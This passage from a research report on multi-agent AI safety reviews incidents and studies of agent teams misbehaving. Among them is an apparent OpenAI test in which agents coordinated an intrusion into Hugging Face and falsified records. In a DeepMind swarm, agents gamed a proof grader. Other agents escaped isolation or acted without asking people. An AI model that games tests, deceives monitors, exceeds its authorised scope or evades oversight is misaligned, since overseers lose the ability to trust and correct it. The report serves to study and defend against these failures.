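| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large. Most of these agents seem to have changed target because they read about a success and concluded that it could help them. Only a quarter mentioned being given the work, so a rule about which agents may give orders would not have covered most of the switch. The same could happen in the invoice team if A3 posted that payments go faster without the fraud check and A4 confirmed it. Every agent might drop the check within the hour without any agent telling another to.

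The 90% figure does not show how a typical agent would react, because tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, and those that did had already started using a channel they weren't supposed to have.

### The group outlasts its coordinators

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues believe that some outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

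This could mean that the group couldn't function without its coordinators. But many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack hadn't produced any useful information about the scorer, so the remaining agents also had less reason to continue. Dochkina separated these causes better by removing a single hub agent.

The attack continued, and according to OpenAI, agents copied Hugging Face's source code on 13 July. By then another agent had become an important coordinator, and it was the first known to have signed its messages. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents later that day.

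A later wave of agents found the board still in place and began signing their messages too. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the attackers had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control there. Ending an agent's run removes it from the team, but later agents can still pick up its methods, and even its access, from what it left behind.

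OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and blamed an autonomous system of agents, but didn't know which model the agents used. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

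### Scope, refusal and calling a person

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their transcripts that their actions were unintended or outside the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. The check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 attackers thought the same way.

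Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did decide to stay out of activity it recognised as malicious. Another could have restarted or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using stolen credentials.

One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. Following the group's own rules, it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But the agents were deciding among themselves what was acceptable while they were breaking into a company's systems.

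Wijk and colleagues also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, but none of them did it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report because the test had no user to write to. These agents had spent days looking for ways out of their isolation, but they didn't look for a way to report. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, including one that saw an exposed private key and called for urgent containment.

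Anthropic's quarrelling agents asked for human help, perhaps because they had an obvious place to leave a message in their shared code. Having such a place probably wouldn't have been enough to prompt a report from the OpenAI agents that thought reporting was somebody else's job.

### Why the agents worked together

Reward-seeking explains what most of the agents wanted, which was to pass a test. Almost all of those that joined the attack in the busiest hour hoped to learn about the scorer. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one training task, an agent got hold of the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward.

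It is harder to see why an agent that only wanted to pass its own test would give up its run for others. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chance of passing for each of $n$ other agents by $d$. If the agent gives each of the others a weight $w$ relative to itself, it should volunteer when

$$w\,n\,d>p.$$

With $p=0.02$, $n=300$ and $d=0.01$, any weight above about 0.007 is enough. Many volunteers believed their tasks were already lost, and one described its utility as "maybe already near zero". Their sacrifices therefore show some concern for other agents, but not necessarily much. Another agent had proposed a risky kind of experiment, but removed its own version minutes before handing in its work because the experiment might have made it fail.

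Training is a likely source of that concern. The research model was trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's models can message one another, and they can also start a few subagents and delegate work to them. An agent trained this way practises assigning and accepting work, which would help to explain why PHASEONE[big] gave out assignments and why other agents accepted them.

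OpenAI believes that the habit carried over to channels it hadn't provided. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply. This is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without the collaboration tool. An OpenAI researcher gave Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, which they couldn't investigate because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, powered about 5% of the attacking agents. This doesn't show that Sol was less likely to join, because the number of agents started on each model isn't available.

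Peer influence is the hardest part to measure. The recruiters changed some agents' minds. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to. The mass switch on 11 July is weaker evidence of peer pressure, because copies of one model often make the same choice anyway. Researchers could test for peer pressure by giving isolated agents the same technical information and showing only some of them signs that hundreds of peers were acting on it.

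In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The tests measured whether agents break into systems, so they do not show whether agents would still follow the same instructions after finding a board full of requests for help.

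### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from the research model but couldn't question it or run new tests. OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

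OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available during the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set, available during the third visit, covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and could link 99 of them to an agent in the set.

The interpretation is less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the attacking agents look better coordinated than they were. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records to try to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI could remove non-public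 information from the published account, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding and didn't yet cover tests like these. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it's easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

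An alert also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June, responders to an alert found the message board but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

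## A Google DeepMind research team of 100 agents that split over cheating

Google DeepMind gave a team of 100 agents official channels from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise the message board on which they planned their attack. Few of OpenAI's agents opposed that attack, but when some of DeepMind's agents began to cheat, a larger group investigated the cheating, warned others and complained. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026. They conclude that agent teams need their own institutions to penalise cheating and give the agents a say in making the rules.

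### A competition among colleagues

All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, according to the technology site tbreak, but each had a randomly assigned mathematical specialty. The instructions described them as peers at a scientific conference. They had 71 mathematical statements to prove, ranging from easy exercises to unproven conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof step by step.

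The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The agents also had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances.

The researchers banned cheating and warned the agents that any fraudulent proof would be rejected with zero credit. But the system also locked each problem permanently once the grader accepted a submission (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Each problem could therefore have only one winner, even though the researchers had told the agents to collaborate.

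### How the false proofs spread

The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, stuck on a hard problem, found that the grader checked the form of a submission more thoroughly than its meaning, and worked out a general way to get worthless proofs accepted. By 12:43 the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Their pace had risen from one problem every 92 seconds to one every 48, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder.

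Other agents picked up the method without Prover-theta having to persuade them. They were already searching the library for useful techniques, and they found the false proofs next to the genuine ones, with the same mark of approval. They worked out the method and copied it into their own reference files. Later it also spread through private messages.

In the invoice team, this could happen if the company saved every accepted match as an example for A3 and A4 to learn from. If A3 found a wording that the matching software accepts without a delivery note, A4 would soon see it among the approved examples and might take it for good practice.

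Deleting the bad example would help only if A4 hadn't copied it yet. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) found that harmful group behaviour often survived the removal of any single message, because other messages could sustain it. Prover-theta had also saved its discovery in its memory for future runs.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

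| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the method despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and opposed it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

The widely reported figures of 14% cheating and about a quarter opposing are right, but they understate how divided the informed agents were. Of the 38% of agents that knew about the method, 63% opposed it and 37% used it. If the method had spread more slowly, more agents would have had to choose, and these figures don't show what they would have done. The groups also overlap somewhat. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 472* that some of the agents that adopted the method also reported the flaw and suggested repairs.

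Although the agents were copies of one model, they may have split because they had different specialties and came across the false proofs at different moments. Some found them while looking for ideas, and others after losing a problem they had been working on. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, often made the same choice.

### Why some agents gave in

Prover-mu, one of the agents that turned to cheating, at first took the threat of zero credit seriously. After seeing false proofs get through, it decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma and then cheated faster as the problems ran out. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheating agents with honest mathematics and gave up after they took its problems.

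The threat was weak even without the bluff. An agent whose false proof was rejected would get zero credit, which is also what it would get for failing to solve the problem. Let $h$ be the chance that an agent solves a problem honestly and $q$ the chance that the grader catches a false proof. An agent that cares only about credit does better by cheating when

$$1-q>h.$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of proving a hard conjecture, the threat deters it only if the grader catches at least 98% of false proofs. Most agents that knew about the method still didn't use it, so they can't have cared only about credit.

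### What the opposition achieved

Prover-beta investigated after losing a difficult problem and found the false proofs in the library. It told three other agents that they had all "been swindled", filed reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped work until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Prover-rho tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed its own report and left. Several agents proposed better checks, including a test of whether each submission proved the required statement.

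None of this stopped the cheating. Kumari reports that the agents couldn't remove false proofs, reopen problems or penalise anyone. Their complaints went to a channel that the researchers read only after the run. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognise wrongdoing but had no means to act on it.

That seems right, but the unread channel may also have done harm. An agent that thinks it has alerted the organisers has less reason to try anything else. Prover-beta's boycott made sense only if somebody was there to respond to it. With nobody there, an honest agent that stopped work left more problems for the cheats. Even someone who checked the complaints hourly could easily have been too late.

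Still, in contrast to DeepMind's agents, investigators found no OpenAI agent that had alerted a person. DeepMind's agents had a tool for complaints and an explicit ban they could cite. They also had a reason to complain, because every false proof took a problem away from agents working on it honestly. OpenAI's agents lost nothing when a peer cheated, and often hoped to benefit.

It is therefore unclear whether agents would protest as readily against a fraud that harmed only outsiders. A5 may have no personal stake in whether the company pays a forged invoice. Some of the whistleblowers may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Prover-phi guessed that the unsolved problems were there to test the agents' alignment, though The Next Web reports that the researchers had set out to study collaboration.

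### A warning that worked elsewhere

The ban on cheating failed, but a short warning was very effective in another experiment. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that cause agents who adopt them to pass them on. They used a language model to write such ideas and improve them over many rounds of trials. Some were harmless, such as a passion for whales, while others called for AI systems to dominate people.

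In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers planted an idea in one agent's instructions and let that agent message the others. With Gemini 3 Flash, a call for AI supremacy spread, and in some trials the agents abandoned their work for it. But seriously harmful actions were rare, and three of the six models tested with this idea were immune to it.

In the other setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent meets $k$ others and passes the idea on with probability $p$ each time, the idea grows when

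$$k\,p>1.$$

Agents that saved the idea in a file that was part of their instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings were enough for it to spread. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time and needed six. By the same reasoning, an entry in DeepMind's library could reach 99 other agents, so a method could spread even if only slightly more than 1% of them adopted it.

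Adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. The protection held even when the researchers evolved new versions of the ideas to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes talked infected ones out of the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. Their settings were artificial, and they optimised the ideas for only two models, so a more determined attacker might do better.

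The contrast with DeepMind's result is sharpest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the paired meetings, it strongly resisted harmful ideas and recognised self-copying instructions as unsafe, but in DeepMind's study, agents running on it copied a method for cheating even though their instructions forbade it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A planted idea instructs an agent to do something unrelated to its task, and the instruction to copy the idea makes it recognisable. DeepMind's false proofs contained no such instructions and helped agents with their assigned task. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warned agents of the specific danger, while DeepMind's agents had only a general ban and a threat that they soon saw fail. A warning that the library might contain false proofs could have worked better, although some agents knew the proofs were false and used the method anyway.

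So it would be wrong to conclude that every kind of harmful behaviour is easy to stop from spreading between agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between how harmful behaviour starts, how it spreads, and whether exposed agents reject or correct it. A warning helps agents reject a bad idea, but the whistleblowing agents in DeepMind's team had already rejected the cheating and lacked the power to correct it.

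Conformity may be harder to reverse than persuasion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that behaved well alone could settle into a harmful position together. Adding enough stubborn agents that argued for that position could cause this. The others could remain stuck even after the stubborn agents left, because each still saw a majority around it that held the position. This is an example of Anderson's general point that a group need not have the safety properties of its members.

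### Penalties and rules made by agents

Paglieri and colleagues don't think better grading is enough, because agents will search for flaws faster and more persistently than people can repair them. They turn to Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. The library was also a shared resource, and false proofs polluted it. They take from her the ideas of graduated sanctions, which start light and grow heavier with repeated offences, and collective-choice rules, which let those who must follow the rules help make them.

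A real penalty would change the earlier calculation. If an agent that gets caught also loses $s$ problems' worth of credit, cheating pays only when

$$1-q-q\,s>h.$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 50% chance of being caught cheating, losing the credit for about one other problem is enough to deter it. If the chance of being caught is only 10%, the penalty has to be about nine problems. Penalties therefore can't replace good checking, and the paper may underrate the repairs that its agents proposed. A grader that checked the meaning of each proof would have stopped this method of cheating without any penalties.

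Starting with light penalties is also risky when a team moves this fast. If a first offence brought only a warning and the offender kept its credit, 14 cheats could each take one of the 34 problems without losing anything. Removing every false proof immediately and letting only the additional penalty grow with repeat offences would be safer. The communities Ostrom studied also depended on neighbours who expected to deal with one another for years, whereas DeepMind's contest lasted less than an hour and a half and prover-rho could leave.

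Collective decisions raise a harder problem, because the majority may not know what is going on or may be in the wrong. Most of DeepMind's agents were unaware of the cheating. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had adopted a harmful idea planned to "purge" those that hadn't. One agent noted that the network was "83% pure" and proposed cutting off the one agent that wouldn't acknowledge the new order. If the group had had the formal power to sanction agents, it could have done this under the team's own rules.

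Even honest agents might misuse such a power in a contest, for example by challenging a genuine proof to get the problem reopened. Giving agents small, reversible powers would limit the damage. In the invoice team, A5 could be allowed to hold a payment until another check is complete, but not to expel A7 or change its role.

The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same split appeared in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But repeating a run without sanctions can't show what sanctions would do, and neither these accounts nor Clark and Kumari mention a run in which agents could remove false proofs or penalise cheats. The claim that institutions would have stopped the cheating is therefore a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving only some teams the power to freeze library entries. They should also try removing the lock on solved problems, which may have caused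 much of the pressure to cheat.

### Open channels or isolation

The paper also argues against cutting agents off from one another. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, it warns that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. It recommends channels that are attractive to agents and that people can record and monitor.

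OpenAI's package store supports this argument, and so does an earlier incident. In June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's were allowed to read the web but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway and left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Clark suggests that such improvised channels may become normal as agents grow more capable.

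But these incidents show only that isolation fails when it leaks. The Next Web goes too far in saying that cutting off communication in DeepMind's study would not have prevented the cheating. Prover-theta would still have found its method, but the agents that learned it from the library would have had to discover it themselves. Some might have, since they were copies of the same model, but probably not within half an hour.

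Some experimental evidence supports limiting contact. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared single agents with groups, using seven models and 2,800 runs for each combination of setting and group type. The groups took more misaligned actions and reported more deceptively, even when the risk of detection was high. Groups differ from single agents in more than their ability to communicate, so this isn't a direct test of isolation. In a more direct test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, far fewer agents adopted the infected agent's idea when that agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. However, the researchers had developed the ideas for a team in which the infected agent could message everyone.

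When agents' messages are recorded, overseers can remove particular messages instead of leaving the whole channel open or shutting it off. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* describes a method that identifies the messages responsible for a group's harmful decision, removes them and tests the deciding agents again. Violations fell from 93% to 6% in controlled conversations and from 98% to 9% in conversations that agents generated themselves. These figures cover only conversations that qualified for the analysis. The method also works only on recorded messages, so it would have been little use against notes on a wiki that OpenAI didn't know about.

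The best arrangement probably depends on whether agents need one another's results. Agents that each examine a separate gene lose little if they can't communicate, as long as they really are isolated. Agents that build on one another's proofs need a shared library, but new entries don't have to appear in it immediately. A short delay for an independent check would have given somebody a chance to catch the first false proof before other agents copied it. In the invoice team, A3 and A4 could match invoices without reading each other's notes, but A5 would still need to see every change to a supplier's bank account.

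## Testing a team whose structure will change

In a DeepMind contest where only credit was at stake, agents found a flaw in the grader, and the researchers saw how it divided the group of 100. A company that wants agents to pay its suppliers has to find such problems before the agents handle real money. If the team can change its own structure, the company also has to test structures the team hasn't adopted yet.

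Two reports from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, offer practical guidance. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organisation can analyse the risks of a team whose agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that deal with other organisations' agents.

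### What the tests look for

The 2025 report describes six ways a team can fail even if each agent seems competent. The examples here apply them to the invoice team.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on one agent's error | A1 reads 10,500 as 105,000, and the others process that amount |
| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | A4 writes "cleared" to mean matched, and A8 takes it to mean approved |
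| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share a blind spot | A6 and A7 miss the same forgery |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes | A4 accepts a bad match because A3 sounded sure |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | A5 assumes that A6 has read its warning |
| Mixed motives | Agents' separate goals conflict | A7 wants to pay early for a discount, and A8 wants to hold on to cash |

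To estimate how likely these failures are, Reid and colleagues recommend simulations, analysis of logs, comparison with baselines such as a single agent, tests of individual abilities, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. They arrange the work in four stages. The team of agents starts in simplified simulations, then moves to a sandbox, which imitates real conditions but has no contact with the outside world. It then runs in a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally in full deployment with monitoring. If the results of a stage contradict what the company learned earlier, the company should find out why before going further.

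### Who controls the configuration

The 2025 report assumes that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed, but this still allows some kinds of self-organisation. Its four typical settings include a swarm whose members divide up a shared goal and a network of agents with lasting jobs that find one another as needed. The other two are a single agent and a coordinator with specialists. The organisation picks the setting closest to its own system and concentrates on the failures most common there.

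A self-organising team can move from one setting to another. If A7 starts assigning work to the rest of the invoice team, it becomes a coordinator, and its bad decisions can affect the whole team. A list of likely failures drawn up on the first day would understate that risk.

The 2026 report drops the assumption that one organisation controls every agent. It sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the rules that all the agents can be assumed to share:

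- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. None of them can change the whole system alone.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The tier determines who can fix a problem. As long as all eight invoice agents belong to the company, it can stop any of them. If suppliers' agents join through a shared marketplace, the company can stop its own agents but has to rely on the marketplace's rules to deal with the others. On the open internet, it may not know whom to ask for help.

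This helps with planning, but a team that creates its own links can also change tier, as OpenAI's agents did by posting on a German wiki. A company should therefore test both whether its agents can reach outsiders and how they behave once they do.

### Agents that wait alone and act together

Testing each agent separately is not enough to show that a team is safe, though it would be much simpler. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are individually corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off, can form a team that is not.

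In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose an agent thinks that a payment has a 60% chance of gaining the company 10 and a 40% chance of costing it 10. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If a person will reliably allow a good payment and stop a bad one, waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$ on average. An agent that wants what the person wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to wait for the person's decision.

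People also make mistakes. In the model, a person approves an action of true value $u$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic person. With $\beta=1$, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. If the agent's belief about the value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent waits when

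$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

So the agent asks when it is unsure enough, and stops asking when it is very confident or the person is very erratic.

Agrawal and colleagues then introduce two agents, here called P and Q, that each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and their joint value is $0.4u_P+0.6u_Q$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's $-0.48$. When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other had switched off. The table gives the value each agent expects from every combination of choices, with P's value first.

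| | Q acts | Q waits | Q switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **P waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **P switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

1. Q won't switch off, because it expects more from acting whatever P does.
2. P therefore has to consider only the columns where Q acts or waits. Acting is better for P in both, by −0.10 to −0.18 and by 0.41 to 0.39.
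3. Q can work this out and expects P to act. Acting then gives Q 0.10, while waiting gives it 0.03.

Both agents launch their campaigns without asking, though each expects a better result if both wait.

They do this because waiting gives the manager a new way to go wrong. If P waits while Q acts, the manager can choose to run Q's campaign alone, which P expects to lose money. P prevents this by acting. What matters to P is no longer the value of its own campaign but the difference that its campaign makes once Q's is running:

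$$z=(0.4u_P+0.6u_Q)-u_Q=0.4u_P-0.4u_Q.$$

P expects $z$ to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting has fallen from 0.5 to $0.32/2=0.16$, so P doesn't wait.

The agents stay corrigible if the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. Then $z=u_P$, and Q's choice doesn't affect P's. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. Paying two unrelated suppliers from a full account is close to this case. But suppose A7 and A8 each hold an invoice from the same supplier, which gives a discount worth 0.15 if both are paid today. Each agent values its own payment at 0.4 and would ask before making it. If it expects the other to pay, that value rises to 0.55, which is over the limit, so it pays without asking.

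Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge", meaning that any departure from it can break the result. This is true of a guarantee that covers all possible beliefs, but agents well inside the limit can depart from the additive case somewhat without breaking the result. In the discount example, an agent that valued its payment at 0.1 would still ask. In the advertising example, both agents acting is stable only if each expects its own campaign to be worth more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much. A more reliable manager would also help. If $\beta$ were 0.4, so that the manager approved a campaign worth 1 about 92% of the time, neither agent would launch without asking, even if it expected the other to.

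An earlier version of the paper has an example that is more worrying for testers. Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence agents facing the same threat. Each nation gets 6 if both agents wait and 3 if both act. An agent that acts while the other waits gets 4 and leaves the other with 2. Both outcomes in which the agents do the same thing are stable. If an agent thinks the other will act with probability $q$, acting is better when

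$$3q+4(1-q)>2q+6(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above two thirds. Testers could watch these agents wait a thousand times and still see both act after a single event, such as a new member with a reputation for haste, that changed what they expected of each other.

The model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, but it would also let them mislead each other. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) also analyse agents that can always ask a human for supervision, and work out what an agent facing an adversary must believe to keep asking. Neither paper shows that language models make these calculations. But the proof refutes the general argument that a team must accept correction because each member does.

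### An organisation less careful than its members

Experiments with real models have found a similar gap for ethical behaviour. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to propose a business plan that could easily lead to wrongdoing. One client was a bank that wanted to grow, a goal Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In two more, software teams had to build a news recommender that attracted views and a hospital system that decided at low cost which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

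With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. They recommended more false news and missed more sepsis cases. An AI judge scored the consultancies' proposals from 1 to 7 against principles Anthropic has published for its models, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. The single agents refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded.

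Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored the single agents' proposals higher, at 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI judge gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so it may have exaggerated the gap somewhat.

Splitting up the work seems to have caused part of the problem. A manager passed on narrow assignments, and constraints it didn't write down tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that made financial projections or searched the web usually didn't. Checks by colleagues were also weak. In one run, an agent that had built a balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

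The consultancies also changed who communicated with whom. Agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then left them out of later emails. The objectors kept their roles but lost contact with the colleagues writing the proposal. Anyone who had tested only the original team would have counted the objectors as a safeguard.

The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Better models may close this gap in some cases but not all.

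| Work | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In news recommendation, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Sonnet 4 but not with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. All of these models are now old, and most of the researchers work at Anthropic. A company can't use a model's good behaviour when working alone as evidence of how its team will behave, though the results don't show that teams usually behave worse.

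A group can also do harm that each member would refuse to do alone. Anderson gives the example of hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025. They had it break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of Claude.

Developers seldom publish tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson could find only two kinds in the system cards that accompany new models: Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between agents that run simulated businesses, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

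### Which techniques survive a change of structure

Reid and colleagues consider simulation the most important tool before deployment. They advise testing agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, because even a reworded prompt or a new tool can change how the group behaves. But a self-organising team has no final configuration to copy. The company can still simulate it, as long as the simulation includes the queues, messages and permissions that lead agents to reorganise, and runs long enough for them to do so. A7 took over payments after the queue had grown for six hours, so a two-hour simulation would have tested only the team's original structure.

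The company can still test individual abilities, but it needs more tests. With a fixed structure, it tests each agent only in its own role. If any agent can take any of the five roles, eight different agents need 40 tests. That number is manageable. The tests could show, for example, that A7 is poor at spotting duplicate payments, but not what happens when A7 both approves and pays the same invoice.

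An analysis of weak points goes out of date more quickly when a team's structure can change. Before the invoice team reorganised, A8 was the only agent making payments. Afterwards, A6 was the only one approving invoices, so a backup for A8 would have protected the wrong part of the process.

Logs remain useful if they record the team's configuration along with each action. Otherwise, if errors rise in March, the company can't tell whether the invoices became harder or the team changed. AI judges that read the logs are a bigger problem. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking a judge against human ratings whenever the links between agents change, which could be several times a day. The company could instead check the judge on logs from many configurations to see whether its accuracy varies. It is easier to keep comparing the team with a single agent, whose structure never changes.

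Testers can ask agents to predict what their teammates will do next, then compare the predictions with what happens. This is one of the less common techniques, but it suits a changing team particularly well. If A7 moved to payments an hour ago and A3 still predicts that A7 will approve invoices, A3's information about the team is out of date. The company could run this test after every simulated reconfiguration.

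Checks for shared blind spots also still apply after a team reorganises, because moving an agent to another role doesn't change the model it runs on. Red teaming may even become more useful, because testers can provoke the changes they want to study.

### What 300 successful runs prove

The invoice team has far too many configurations to test them all. Eight agents can fill five roles in $5^8$ ways, or 390,625. There are 28 pairs of agents, and each pair may or may not have a link, which gives $2^{28}$ possible graphs. Together that makes

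$$5^8\times2^{28}\approx10^{14}$$

configurations. At one test a second, trying each one once would take more than three million years. If the direction of each link matters too, as it does when one agent assigns work to another, the number rises to about $3\times10^{22}$.

Most of these configurations are useless, and the team will never try them. The company could therefore run 300 tests on the ones it expects. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that all 300 tests pass is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So if no test fails, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

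But this holds only for the mix of configurations in the tests. If the 300 runs cover ten configurations equally, each has only 30 runs, and the upper bound for any one of them is about 10%. The tests also provide no direct evidence about configurations they left out. If a share $s$ of live work happens in those, and the company assumes nothing about them, it has to allow for all of that work failing. The bound for the whole team becomes

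$$(1-s)\times1\%+s\times100\%.$$

| Successful runs | Live work in untested configurations | Upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 1.0% |
| 300 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 20.1% |

When tests don't cover 20% of a team's work, doing ten times as many test runs barely helps. Cutting the untested share to 2% helps much more.

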